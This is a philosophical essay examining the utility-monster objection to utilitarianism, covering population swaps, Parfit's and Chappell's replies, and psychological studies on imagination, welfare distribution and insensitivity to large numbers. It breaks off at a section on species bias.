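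The argument also doesn't depend on a single being who outweighs everyone, so it avoids that objection to Nozick's monster. Because ten newcomers replace each human, totalists and prioritarians would accept the swaps even if each newcomer were only as happy as that human.

Strong person-affecting views avoid the conclusion that the swap is an improvement. On these views, one world can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. The swap doesn't make the ten newcomers better off than they would have been, because they would not otherwise have existed. Weaker versions treat benefits to particular people as one consideration among several, so the gain in total welfare can still make the swap an improvement overall.

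The strong view has an implausible consequence in an example of Parfit's. A generation can either use up natural resources for its own benefit or conserve them. If it uses them up, the people born later will have mediocre lives, whereas if it conserves them, different people will be born, with much better lives. On the strong view, using them up isn't worse, since the people with mediocre lives would otherwise never have existed.

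The strong view also can't say that a world is equally good before and after its population is swapped for another. If it were, then making one of the newcomers happier at no cost to anyone would make the new world better than the original, even though it would be better for nobody who lived in the original. Hong concludes that defenders of the strong view must hold that different populations can't be ranked against each other. They can deny that replacing humanity would be an improvement, but they can't say that it would be worse.

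One could also accept the early swaps and reject the later ones, on the grounds that human lives matter more when few are left. This conflicts with separability, the principle that when two outcomes differ only in how they affect certain individuals, everyone else's situation has no bearing on which is better. Marcus Fleming derived a theorem from separability in 1952, and Harsanyi later added it to his own case for utilitarianism. Hong's response is roughly to accept only the early swaps, using a theory that gives more weight to the welfare of worse-off groups. Others may hold that the survival of humanity has a value beyond anybody's welfare.

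Hong's swaps determine who will exist in the future and don't involve killing anyone. If a swap meant killing a living human to make room, even a person-affecting view would count it as a loss, because that human would be worse off and nobody who already existed would gain. The argument therefore gives much more direct support to the monster's claim to be created than to its claim to others' lives.

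### Who accepts the claim in print

Many philosophers accept utilitarianism, but far fewer say what they would give a utility monster. *Suicidal Compassion*, an AI Frontiers essay by critics of utilitarianism, warns that a large fraction of people involved in AI development lean towards the theory, and that its impartiality between species could lead them to recommend replacing humans with AIs. Even if the essay is right about how many do, they may never have drawn that conclusion, or may refuse to when someone points it out.

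Torbjörn Tännsjö comes closest to accepting all four of the monster's claims. As a hedonistic utilitarian, he holds that we ought to maximise the sum of happiness, which commits him to each claim whenever granting it would do so. He has explicitly accepted some hard cases, allowing in *Hedonistic Utilitarianism* that we may have to torture one person to make many very happy people happier by an amount too small for them to notice. He thereby accepts the principle behind the monster's claim to others' lives, although in his example the benefits go to many people rather than to one.

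According to a comment on the forum thread *Can human extinction due to AI be justified as good*, Tännsjö has also accepted the claim to be created, arguing in Swedish that we should embrace a future in which blissful robots populate the universe. One could welcome that future and still refuse to kill anyone to bring it about, but under Tännsjö's theory refusing would be wrong if killing would produce more happiness. The theory still allows for caution, because he offers utilitarianism as an account of what makes actions right, not as a method for making decisions, and says that we can never know whether a particular action is right.

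Tännsjö has another argument that could support the monster's claims. The repugnant conclusion is Parfit's name for the implication that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, Tännsjö argues that this counts against total views only if every instance of it seems repugnant, and that some instances don't. A utilitarian could say the same about the monster, since few people object to giving unowned resources to Chappell's suffering creature. But if it seems wrong to feed a village to the monster, that is still evidence against a theory that requires it, even if the theory is reasonable about unowned resources.

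Adelstein accepts that a surgeon should kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, if this is certain to work. Like Tännsjö's torture case, this supports the principle behind the monster's claim to others' lives but doesn't involve one being who gains more than everyone else loses. He argues that we should expect the true moral theory to be counterintuitive, since most people once tolerated slavery. He adds that utilitarians such as Bentham and Mill were ahead of their time on homosexuality and women's suffrage. The utilitarian record is less impressive if we include Edgeworth, who used utilitarianism to defend the privileges of men and aristocrats. And unlike the intuitions that supported slavery, which helped the powerful take from the weak, the intuition against the monster protects those who would lose everything.

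Chappell defends a suffering monster's claims to resources, most confidently when nobody owns the resources. He sets aside questions about rights, so his argument can't establish the monster's claim to others' lives. Ng's defence of interpersonal comparisons can help someone argue for the monster's claims, but it doesn't commit Ng to any of the four.

In *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism*, Rosenqvist (2020) explicitly defends that theory against the utility monster objection. His theory, like Tännsjö's, would grant each of the four claims whenever doing so produced the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. He relies less on arguments for adding up welfare than on doubts about the intuition against the monster. He thinks we may have this intuition because we imagine the wrong case.

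## Whether the intuition comes from a failure of imagination

In *Reasons and Persons*, published ten years after Nozick's book, Parfit (1984) suggested that people picture the wrong case when they think about the utility monster. Rosenqvist's version of this suspicion came much later. If Parfit is right, readers who recoil from the monster are judging a lesser creature, and utilitarians would also refuse to sacrifice everyone to it.

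### A life a million times better

Parfit works out how good the monster's life would have to be for Nozick's example to succeed. In the example, billions of people live on starvation rations while the monster holds everything else. A small fraction of its resources would relieve an enormous amount of misery, so this arrangement can produce the most welfare only if the monster's life is millions of times as good as anybody else's. "Millions" may well be too low. If eight billion people each lost half the value of a good life, the monster would have to gain the value of four billion good lives.

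Parfit asks readers to think of the luckiest person they know and imagine a life a million times as much worth living. The gap between that life and the best human life would resemble the gap between the best human life and an oyster's, if oysters are conscious. He thinks it fair to reply that we can't imagine the monster's life "even in the dimmest way", and that this casts doubt on the force of the example.

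He adds that utilitarians might say we would stop objecting if we could really imagine the monster. It would seem god-like, and our belief in a right to equality with it might waver, just as we don't believe that lower animals have a right to equality with us. But readers who share Nozick's worry that such reasoning makes animals too subordinate to people will not think a god would be entitled to all of us.

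In the book, Parfit was cautious about how much his reply achieves. He called the monster a "deep impossibility", meaning one that would require a major change in the laws of nature, including the laws of human nature, but he allowed that even such a case can partly test a moral principle. Two years later, in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986), he dropped this caution and wrote that we cannot test a principle on a case we cannot even imagine.

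The cautious version is better, partly because something can be possible even if we can't imagine it. Oysters can't imagine human lives, yet human lives exist. The laws of human nature also wouldn't apply to a digital mind, so if Shulman and Bostrom are right about what people may one day build, the monster could be possible but still beyond our imagination.

Parfit also didn't use the reply to rescue totalism. Right after giving it, he calls Z, the huge population in his repugnant conclusion, another utility monster. People in Z have lives that are barely worth living and contain nothing but "muzak and potatoes", but there are so many of them that their total welfare is greater than that of a smaller, better-off population. If ten billion people have a welfare of 100 each and people in Z have 0.01 each, Z contains more welfare once it has over a hundred trillion people. We can imagine Z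 by imagining one drab life and supposing that there are very many of them.

A totalist can't dismiss Z by saying that nobody could produce it. Parfit imagines someone who believes that only the relief of suffering matters, and so must admit that painlessly destroying all life on Earth would be best. He argues that this person can't defend their view by saying that we are unable to do this, because on their view we ought to regret being unable.

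Z makes it harder for a totalist to say that adding up welfare gives absurd results only in cases too strange to imagine. Parfit thinks that if we are convinced Z is worse, we have strong grounds for resisting the total principle. The totalist therefore needs another explanation of why Z seems worse, perhaps that people are insensitive to large numbers. If that explanation works, it may well cover Nozick's monster too, leaving much less for the appeal to imagination to explain. This does not weaken Tännsjö's position, since he already accepts the repugnant conclusion.

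Z doesn't restore Nozick's objection, though. It is an alternative to the smaller, happier population, so nobody in Z takes anything from anyone. Welfare in Z is also perfectly equal, so someone who objects to the monster because it has everything while others have nothing can't object on the same grounds to a world where everybody has muzak and potatoes.

### A monster that starts in agony

Chappell tries to build a monster we can imagine, to test whether one individual's interests could ever outweigh everyone else's. Like Parfit, he can't conceive of a life good enough to make Nozick's sacrifice worthwhile. He suspects there is a limit to how well off one individual can be. If there is, benefits to someone who starts from a neutral level can never outweigh great harms to a great many people.

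One way round the limit is to spread the benefits over time, so that each sacrifice gives the monster another century of the best possible life. Chappell thinks this is not enough. He considers a choice between fifty more good years for certain and a coin toss between a hundred good years and instant death. Taking the coin toss seems imprudent, which suggests to him that a hundred good years are not worth twice as much to one person as fifty. He proposes that much of how well a life goes depends on a few core projects, which a person can complete in a normal lifespan, so that further years are only a minor bonus.

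The preference for the certain fifty years might instead come from caution about risk, in which case it is weak evidence of what the later years are worth. Hedonists also have no obvious reason to discount happy years that come after someone's projects are finished. For them, a monster with an extremely long and happy life is as easy to imagine as Z, since we can picture one happy day and suppose there are very many. Tännsjö and Rosenqvist are hedonists, so they can't easily appeal to Chappell's limit, but they can still say that readers wrongly picture a creature with such a limit.

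Chappell solves this by lowering the monster's starting point. He agrees with Parfit that there is no plausible limit to how bad a total amount of suffering can be, so he imagines a creature that lives for an arbitrarily long time, in terrible pain at every moment, and that nobody can kill. When he first sketched the argument on his blog in 2018, a commenter pointed out that if the creature could be killed, killing it would be best, since its suffering would end and everyone else could keep their cake.

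Suppose we find a large pile of unowned resources. Anything in it that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of torture. Anyone who agrees with Chappell that the monster should get the whole pile must give up the idea that one being's interests can never outweigh everyone else's.

But one can agree that the monster should get the whole pile without adding up anyone's welfare. The monster needs each item more than anyone else does, so a person who refuses to combine different people's claims, and simply helps whoever has the strongest individual claim, would also give it everything. The case therefore shows that one being can deserve all of a resource, but it gives totalism little support against theories that reach the same verdict differently.

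In the harder case, where people already hold the resources, Chappell stipulates that there will be no future generations to consider. Humanity can either enjoy its last few years before it collapses or end itself early to relieve the monster. He defends the second choice by comparing his own death with the centuries of agony the monster would otherwise suffer.

This comparison sets one human death against centuries of pain. The same reasoning would justify the deaths of eight billion people only if each death spared the monster additional centuries of pain. At two centuries per death, the monster must be facing 1.6 trillion years of torture, more than a hundred times the age of the universe. It isn't clear that anyone grasps that much suffering better than they grasp Parfit's millionfold bliss. We imagine a very bad day and then multiply it. If that is good enough for suffering, it is hard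 to see why it isn't good enough for happiness, unless something like Chappell's point about core projects is right.

Chappell offers two explanations of why Nozick's case seems so much worse than his own. According to the more ambitious one, we try to imagine a being with an unlimited capacity for happiness, fail, and picture one with an ordinary limit instead. Utilitarians agree that sacrificing everybody to make such a creature slightly happier would be terrible. Our judgement about that creature is correct, but we mistake it for Nozick's.

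He offers the other explanation to readers who insist they can imagine Nozick's monster. The suffering monster is the worst-off being in existence, while Nozick's starts at a neutral level or above. Most people are somewhat drawn to prioritarianism, which favours the suffering monster much more than Nozick's. On this explanation, Nozick's case draws on a familiar prioritarian intuition and adds no distinctive objection.

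Chappell considers this result comforting for utilitarians, who have to deal with prioritarianism anyway. Someone deciding whether to accept the monster's claims has less reason to be comforted, because an objection can be sound without being new. If prioritarianism is true, totalism is false. Chappell mentions that some utilitarians regard prioritarianism as a minor variant of their own view, but the two views can favour opposite worlds in the case of a blissful monster.

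### Ten resources and ten beings

A referee for Chappell's article suggested a case that prioritarianism doesn't explain. The monster has a welfare of −220, and nine others are at −200. Each of ten resources can relieve two points of suffering for the monster or one for anybody else. If each being gets one, the monster rises to −218 and the others to −199. If the monster gets all ten, everyone ends up at −200. Some people may prefer to share the resources out, even though the monster is worse off and gains more from each.

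Chappell replies by asking what principle could justify sharing. Identical treatment is fair when everyone's interests are identical, but here it ignores the monster's greater need and greater capacity to benefit. He adds that even if he is wrong, the judgement in favour of sharing is likely to be tentative, which makes it weak evidence against utilitarianism.

His argument is the stronger of the two. Giving the monster everything produces a total of −2,000 instead of −2,009, leaves everyone equal, and does the most for the worst off. Utilitarians, egalitarians and prioritarians can all support it, so the case can't help anyone choose between their views.

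Suppose that ten beings, one of them the utility monster, each start with a welfare of +200, and that each of ten resources gives two points to the monster or one to anybody else. If the monster gets all ten, it rises to 220 while the others stay at 200, for a total of 2,020. If everyone gets one, the monster has 202 and the others 201, for a total of 2,011. Totalism favours giving the monster everything, while egalitarians, and prioritarians who give enough extra weight to the worse off, would share. The monster's life becomes only a tenth better, which isn't hard to imagine, so Parfit's reply doesn't explain the reaction of readers who would share the resources.

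### Mistaking welfare for money

Utilitarians can try to explain the wish to share as a confusion between welfare and the things that produce it. Caring more about gains to the worst off makes sense when the gains are in money, because money usually does more for the poor. But ten units of welfare are ten units whoever gets them, because the measurement already includes the fact that extra money does less for people who have more.

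In *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, Greene and Baron (2001) tested whether people respect this difference. In two studies, subjects judged how desirable distributions of money or life expectancy were. They were less sensitive to changes at the top of each scale than at the bottom. The subjects also rated how good each outcome would be for the person who got it, then judged distributions described by those ratings instead of by dollars or years. They were again less sensitive to changes at the top, and to the same degree.

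Suppose someone rates an income of $20,000 at 50 out of 100, $40,000 at 70 and $100,000 at 90. Going from 50 to 70 takes an extra $20,000, and going from 70 to 90 takes an extra $60,000, so the ratings already allow for the declining value of money. If this person then says that raising somebody from 50 to 70 improves a society more than raising somebody from 70 to 90, they seem to be allowing for that decline twice.

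In one experiment, Greene and Baron found a similar pattern with gambles, where people were cautious about utility as well as money. They conclude that people apply a reasonable rule of thumb too broadly, and that this may explain a classic objection to utilitarian distributions. Their finding also weakens Chappell's argument about the extra fifty years. If people are mistakenly cautious when they gamble with welfare, their preference for a certain fifty years is poor evidence that a hundred years would be worth less than twice as much. A utilitarian who uses both the limit on welfare and Greene and Baron's explanation needs other support for the limit.

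It is also easy to slip from welfare to wealth in an argument. Crooked Timber's *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023) answers the utility monster by pointing out that small improvements for a hundred people outweigh a trillionaire's loss of utility. This is plausible because trillionaires are humans with more money than they can enjoy, whereas Nozick's monster by definition keeps gaining more utility than everyone else. The post defends a form of utilitarianism, so critics of the theory aren't the only ones who put a rich human in the monster's place. But it treats utility as a way of comparing allocations, not as a real thing, and someone who shares that view may see no reason to take Nozick's stipulation seriously.

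Greene and Baron's subjects may not have been confused. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, argue that the steps on a scale can feel equally large without being equally valuable. Someone might agree that going from 3 to 4 out of 10 is as big a change in life satisfaction as going from 8 to 9, but still believe the first change matters more.

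To find out how people value such changes, Cooper and colleagues surveyed 300 people in Britain in April 2025, chosen to match the population by age, sex and party support. Participants read descriptions of five lives, from someone who loves their job, family and sport to someone too ill to work or visit friends, and rated each person's likely satisfaction from 0 to 10. Some participants, assigned at random, chose between gambles on these lives before rating them, to guard against the ratings influencing their choices. The rest gave their ratings first. In the gambles about personal risk, participants chose between living one life for certain and having a medical treatment that could lead to a better life or a worse one, and in some cases to death. Other choices concerned societies in which participants did not know their own place.

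Most people, whatever their politics, gave more weight to gains at the bottom of the satisfaction scale. They were also more averse to inequality in a society than to personal risk. If they were only applying a habit of discounting gains at the top of any scale, we would expect the two aversions to be about equally strong. The difference suggests that many of them also cared about how welfare is distributed.

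Some of their caution could still come from people's tendency to give small chances too much weight. Cooper and colleagues tested how sensitive their results were to this tendency. They also cite a 2018 study by Peasgood and others that avoided the problem by using time trade-offs, in which people say how many years they would give up to live the remainder in a better state. That study found the same bend in the value of life satisfaction, though only a mild one.

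Pain is a useful comparison because it affects welfare directly, whereas money has to be spent first. In *Social redistribution of pain and money*, Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2015) let people reallocate painful stimuli between themselves and others, and offered them equivalent choices with money. On average, people tried to equalise both, and they were more altruistic with pain than with money. This is a problem for the view that egalitarian choices come from thinking about money. But a utilitarian can answer that a tenth shock may hurt more than a first, so sharing out the shocks could reduce the total pain.

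Greene and Baron describe their subjects as people who overuse a rule that serves utilitarian ends. Sheskin and Baumard (2016), in *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, doubt that ordinary moral judgement aims to maximise welfare at all. In their studies, people thought maximising welfare was sometimes acceptable but not required. People also rejected trade-offs in which one person's loss would equal another's gain, although a utilitarian would be indifferent. On this account, someone who refuses to feed the monster may not be attempting a utilitarian calculation, so the refusal need not be a mistake in one.

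Other research is more favorable to utilitarianism. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) cites work by Bruner in which participants preferred the distribution with the highest total to the one that did most for the worst off. The paper also cites several studies in which a model of inequality aversion fitted people's choices better than the utilitarian sum. These findings are compatible, since a person can care about equality without giving absolute priority to whoever has least. But Bruner's participants were dividing resources, so their preference for the highest total may not apply to welfare.

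### How much of the intuition this explains

The failure of imagination that Parfit describes is most likely to matter when the monster takes everything from billions of people. It should matter less when there are fewer victims, because the monster then needs to gain less. Yet many people would probably still refuse to let it eat a village of 200, even if it gained more than the villagers lost. Confusing welfare with money doesn't explain that refusal either, because the villagers lose their lives rather than their savings. That confusion better explains why people want to share out a windfall, although Greene and Baron asked about ordinary sums of money and ordinary lifespans, not about monsters.

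If readers picture a creature with a limited capacity for happiness, they are reacting to a different case, and even a committed critic of utilitarianism can agree that their reaction isn't evidence about Nozick's. Greene and Baron's explanation is harder to defend without assuming what is in dispute. Caring more about welfare gains for worse-off people is an error only if equal gains matter equally whoever gets them, which prioritarians deny. It would help to tell the subjects that their ratings had already allowed for the declining value of money and let them answer again. Subjects who said they had been thinking about money would have made a mistake by their own standards, while those who said that worse-off people should come first would hold a moral view that only a moral argument could show to be wrong.

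Some critics say they can imagine the monster and still object. Such reports are hard to assess, because someone who claims to picture a life a million times better than ours may be picturing a very happy human and calling that life a million times better. But the same doubt applies to a utilitarian who pictures the monster and finds its claims acceptable. Parfit's suggestion that our belief in equality might waver in front of a god-like being is also a guess about a reaction nobody has had.

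Critics can also object to the monster's claims without imagining the monster. A mathematician can prove things about figures with 999 and 1,000 sides, even though nobody can visualise them clearly enough to tell them apart. Similarly, a critic can take Nozick's description as given and reason that the monster is already better off than everyone else, that the others would be ruined, and that no gain to the best off could justify this. The argument rests on a general principle whose support comes from cases we can imagine, such as the ten beings who start at +200.

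The weak point in this reasoning is the claim that *no* gain could be large enough. Someone can want to share out ten small benefits without accepting that claim. Even a prioritarian who adds up the square roots of everyone's welfare will side with the monster if it is happy enough. To rule out every monster, the critic needs a stronger principle, perhaps that the moral value of one being's welfare approaches a ceiling, and small cases give little guidance on whether there is one. Utilitarians have a similar problem. Adding up welfare seems most obviously right when a doctor can save five patients instead of one, and utilitarians extend that judgment to amounts of welfare that no one can picture.

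Utilitarians can answer that they accept the monster's claims because of a general theory, not an intuition in its favour. That is a fair reply, but applying the theory also takes imagination. Harsanyi's impartial observer has to compare a one-in-1,000 chance of being the monster with the certainty of an ordinary life. Someone who cannot imagine the monster's life even dimly cannot judge how good that chance is.

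## Whether the intuition comes from insensitivity to large numbers

Someone can understand that the monster gains an enormous amount and still react as if it gained much less. Scope insensitivity is the tendency to neglect the size of a problem when judging how much it matters. If readers treat the monster's gain this way, they give it little extra weight as it grows and side with the victims however large it becomes. Unlike Parfit's suggestion about unimaginable lives, this explanation rests on an effect that researchers have measured many times, though mostly in people's offers of money.

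### Birds and lives

In the best-known example, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups of people how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The first group could save 2,000 birds, the second 20,000 and the third 200,000. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average offer by a tenth.

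People sometimes give more weight to proportions than to numbers when lives are at stake. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, trace this finding to several researchers of the 1990s, including the psychologist Paul Slovic. They also describe a later experiment in which participants preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900, although this preference weakened on reflection.

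Surveys of how much people would pay give more mixed evidence than the bird study suggests. Critics of such surveys had claimed that few studies, apart from work by Exxon and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, had tested for insensitivity by asking separate groups about different quantities. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* replies that there are over thirty. In *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999), separate groups offered more to protect a larger set of species than a smaller one. The difference disappeared when the same people valued both sets, even though seeing them side by side should make the larger one more noticeable.

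Researchers also disagree about how much offers should rise. An expert panel advised that a survey is unreliable if its results show "inadequate responsiveness" to the size of the environmental damage. Desvousges and two co-authors later proposed criteria for judging whether responsiveness is adequate. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues dispute their approach in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016).

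These offers probably don't measure moral judgement at all. Someone who can spare only $80 will offer $80 whether it would save 2,000 birds or 200,000. Others may offer what they consider their fair share, or enough to feel satisfied that they have helped. *Scope Insensitivity*, an online essay, cites a suggestion by Kahneman and two colleagues that people use dollar amounts to express an attitude, such as how upset they are about drowning birds. *The Case for Diminishing Marginal Existence Values* suggests that flat offers may not be a mistake, because people may value each additional animal less once many are safe.

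A reader who judges the monster isn't paying for anything, so a limited budget can't explain their reaction. But the studies are weaker evidence of a mistake in the monster's case. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* points out that the studies compare larger and smaller groups suffering the same harm. Everyone agrees that 200,000 drowned birds are worse than 2,000, so we can tell that responding the same way to both is a mistake. There is no similar agreement about how a large gain for one being compares with losses to others.

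### Experiments on totals of happiness

Caviola and colleagues avoided the problem with money by asking people directly about happy and unhappy populations. They ran nine experiments with a total of 5,776 participants recruited online in the United States. Four tested whether people care about the total happiness in a population or the average.

In one of the four studies, 789 people chose between two possible civilisations, one ten times as large as the other. The researchers told them that neither civilisation would run out of resources or become overpopulated, and that everyone in both would be equally happy. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strong preference for the larger), with 4 meaning no preference. The average was 5.12 when the choice was between 1,000 and 10,000 people, 4.33 between one million and ten million, and 3.71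 between one billion and ten billion, which is a slight preference for the smaller civilisation.

Participants who considered unhappy civilisations gave average ratings of 3.04, 2.56 and 2.32, so their preference for the smaller one grew stronger as the sizes increased. If people couldn't tell a billion from ten billion, we would expect them to become indifferent in both cases. A general dislike of huge populations fits the results better. Ratings also fell, from 4.65 to 3.48, when the inhabitants were neither happy nor unhappy, and several participants said they still worried about crowding.

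Another experiment came closer to testing what happens when total happiness becomes enormous. In it, 461 participants compared a population of 1,000 people at +100, the best bliss imaginable, with a larger population at a lower level of happiness. Some were told to answer quickly and others to think hard. They answered on a scale where 7 meant definitely choosing the population with the greater total happiness.

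| Larger population | Its total, compared with the smaller population's | Quick answers | Reflective answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at +90 | 90 times | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at +70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at +50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at +50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at +50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Lowering each person's happiness from +90 to +50 changed participants' ratings by about two points, while multiplying the population by 10,000 changed them by less than a third of a point. When the people were unhappy, the same increase in population moved reflective answers by a full point towards the view that the total matters.

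These results look like scope insensitivity, but Caviola and colleagues also suggest that participants may have had a minimum acceptable average happiness in mind, and that no total could make up for an average below it. They add that +90 is easy to recognize as very good on a scale that ends at 100, whereas a total of nine million has nothing to compare it with.

Many participants also had trouble with the arithmetic. In a third experiment, only 47% recognised that 4,000 people at +60 had the same total happiness as 6,000 people at +40. But those who answered every question about totals and averages correctly showed the same preference for the happier, smaller population, so mistakes in multiplication can't fully explain that preference.

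A preference for high averages doesn't explain why people reject the monster's claims. In the earlier example with 1,000 beings, the monster's world has the higher average as well as the higher total, so someone who judged only by the average would choose it. People's weak response to enormous totals could still apply to the monster, but in these experiments the totals grew because there were more people, and nobody's happiness exceeded +100. Participants never judged a single being whose own welfare grew a thousandfold. Reinstein, who summarised two expert evaluations of the study for The Unjournal, calls it a strong start that needs further work before anyone can be confident about what most people think.

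### Why Broome and Huemer distrust these intuitions

*Weighing Lives* (Broome 2004) argues that nobody should trust their intuitions about tens of billions of people, because "these numbers are beyond intuition". Broome compares moral judgement to building bridges. People who bridged streams with logs had enough experience of wood to judge a log by eye. Engineers who began to span wide rivers with steel had to calculate instead, and the cables of a suspension bridge look far too thin to hold it up. We formed our moral intuitions by dealing with a few people at a time, so Broome thinks we need a theory for larger numbers. We depend on it even more than engineers depend on theirs, because nothing as obvious as a bridge collapse exposes a moral mistake.

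Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) uses a similar argument to defend the repugnant conclusion. Imagining a billion years feels almost the same as imagining a million. We would hardly be more enthusiastic about a billion years of some pleasure than about a million, though we would be getting a thousand times as much. Huemer infers that our feelings about a large population depend heavily on how happy its members are and very little on how many there are. We would react this way whether or not the numbers mattered morally, so our reaction isn't evidence about whether they do. The later results for happy populations fit his description fairly well.

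Huemer also argues that we underestimate how small amounts add up. Slovic and two colleagues found in 1978 that people were more willing to wear seat belts when told their lifetime risk of injury than when told the risk per trip. Huemer gives the example of a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick. Most people guess that folding it in half fifty times would make it less than a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles thick.

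To correct for our insensitivity to large numbers, Huemer shrinks a case until we can grasp both sides. Some philosophers think that no amount of mild pleasure could be as good as fifty years of ecstasy. Huemer instead compares one second of ecstasy with a thousand years of mild pleasure, and the ecstasy no longer seems better.

Neither argument gives a utilitarian enough reason to accept the monster's claims. Broome says we should use a theory to extend our moral thinking from familiar cases to larger ones, but prioritarians can do that too. Huemer lists several other reasons to revise an intuition, such as its lack of support from other intuitions. He thinks the intuition against the repugnant conclusion has little such support. The intuition against feeding a village to the monster has more, because it fits with widespread beliefs about killing and sharing.

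The argument from large numbers also has trouble with cases that involve fewer people. Jacobsson (2019), in *The Repugnant Conclusion and intuitions about large number cases*, suggests that Broome would find it hard to defend totalism against such versions of the repugnant conclusion. Gustafsson (2022), in *Our intuitive grasp of the repugnant conclusion*, proposes that extreme trade-offs are to blame, not large numbers as such. Jacobsson replies that Gustafsson would then have to explain why people's judgements about these cases are so systematic.

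### Pummer's reply

Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, grants that we can't properly imagine very large numbers but argues that our intuitions can still guide us. He considers the claim that enough very mild hangnail pains, each lasting a minute and felt by a different person, would be worse than two years of excruciating torture for one person. Many people think this is false, but sceptics about intuitions involving large numbers answer that we picture far too few hangnails.

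Pummer asks what we would think if we could picture any number of hangnail pains. He starts with quantities he believes we can imagine. A year contains about 525,000 minutes, so we can think of one person with a hangnail for a year, then of 16 such people, then of 128. The torture seems worse than 4 years of hangnail pain, worse than 8, and so on up to 128, and many people feel just as confident at the last step as at the first. Pummer argues that if our judgement were going to reverse at some larger number, we should be losing confidence as we approach it. Since we aren't, we have some reason to think it would never reverse.

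A sceptic could extrapolate in the opposite direction. Perhaps 10,000 hangnail pains are worse than one second of torture, 20,000 are worse than two seconds, and so on. Pummer replies that people lose confidence in this series once the torture lasts for minutes or hours. This also casts doubt on Huemer's remedy. A second of torture is easier to imagine than two years of it, but shrinking the case may remove what made it matter, such as the ruin of someone's life.

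Pummer's argument is weakest where it relies on our confidence staying the same. After seven folds, Huemer's sheet of paper is about an eighth of an inch thick, and anyone watching would be just as sure as before that fifty folds would leave it shorter than a house. If hangnails become worse than torture only after a trillion years, then 128 years is a tiny fraction of the time needed, and we shouldn't expect to feel any difference by then. Steady confidence may even be a symptom of insensitivity, which can also appear with much smaller numbers. Desvousges's respondents offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 20,000.

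Pummer claims only that people who share his intuition have a reason to believe it, and he doesn't say how strong that reason is. Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, goes further and rejects the sceptics' whole case. He argues that neither the flat offers of money, nor people's diminishing sensitivity to lives lost or saved, nor the limits of the brain's systems for representing number should persuade us to distrust these intuitions.

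### Multiplying the monster's gain by a thousand

In Nozick's case, the monster's gain is enormous, but so is the number of its victims, which is in the billions. Readers who can't feel the difference between a thousand victims and a billion will underestimate the losses as well as the gain, and nobody has shown which error is larger. Mogensen also discusses evidence that single victims move people more than groups do. If this affected readers' judgments here, it would favour the monster, which is one individual with a lot to lose.

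Smaller cases are more informative, because totalism supports the monster as soon as it gains more than its victims lose. Suppose the monster eats one villager who had 40 good years left, and gains 80 equally good years by doing so. Totalism implies that this is the better outcome. Anyone who still objects isn't confused by large numbers, because the case involves none. A totalist would expect the verdict to reverse once the monster gains more than 40 years, whereas in Pummer's case that point may lie far beyond anything we can picture.

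Suppose the monster gains 80,000 good years from eating the villager, a thousand times as many as before. An unchanged verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. A utilitarian who accepted the claim at 80 years will accept it at 80,000. Someone who believes that no benefit to others could justify killing an innocent person will refuse both times, and so may someone who thinks it unfair for one being to flourish at another's expense, however much it gains. But people who think rights can give way when enough is at stake should find the second case harder than the first. If they don't, they may be insensitive to the size of the gain.

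Caviola and colleagues describe a 2001 pilot study in which the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked participants to imagine a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. In a second version, ten people would each get one minute of pleasure. Everyone refused to press the button. When asked what would change their minds, the lowest answer in the first version was 800 minutes of pleasure, while in the second all but one participant said that no number of people would be enough. At least one participant would therefore let a large enough gain to a single person outweigh someone else's pain, but with only 14 participants, the study shows little about how common this is.

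It also matters that the question was about pressing a button. Caviola and colleagues found that people wanted roughly one and a half to three times as many happy people as unhappy ones before they considered it better for a world to exist than not. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, the ratio was about a hundred to one when people were asked whether they would push a button to create the world. Caviola and colleagues warn that the wording of the questions may explain some of this gap. Even so, people who refuse to feed the villager to the monster may be objecting to the act rather than the outcome.

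An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the size of the monster's gain and how the monster gets it. Some participants would read that the monster gains twice as much as the others lose, and some that it gains 2,000 times as much. In some versions the monster would kill a villager, and in others it would receive minerals that nobody owns. Participants would say which outcome is better and, separately, whether anyone should bring it about. If the objection is about rights, it should be strong when the monster kills and mostly disappear when the monster receives the minerals. If the objection is about fairness, it should persist in the minerals case but weaken when the monster starts out worse off than the others. If the cause is insensitivity to large numbers, the thousandfold increase should make little difference even to how participants rank the outcomes.

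That last result would still be ambiguous, because people might believe that one being's welfare can count only up to a limit. The researchers would need to ask participants how much better the larger gain is for the monster itself. Those who call it only slightly better have failed to register the number, while anyone who calls it a thousand times better but keeps the same ranking has understood the number and holds a moral view about how much the monster's gain should count.

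Caviola and colleagues ran part of this experiment when they varied the total and asked some participants to reflect. But none of their nine experiments included a being that gains by making others worse off, so their results can't show whether people who reject the monster's claims are insensitive to its gain or object to the way it gains.

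## Whether the intuition comes from bias towards our own species

Everyone who has judged Nozick's case is human, and in his version the monster eats humans. A judge who stood to lose from a verdict would have to step aside, but no one outside our species is available to judge this case instead. Utilitarians may therefore suspect that people reject the monster's claims because they belong to the group the monster would eat.

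Having a stake in a question doesn't make someone's answer wrong. Slaves who condemned slavery had more to gain from abolition than anyone else, and they were right. The utilitarian therefore has to identify a particular bias behind the intuition.

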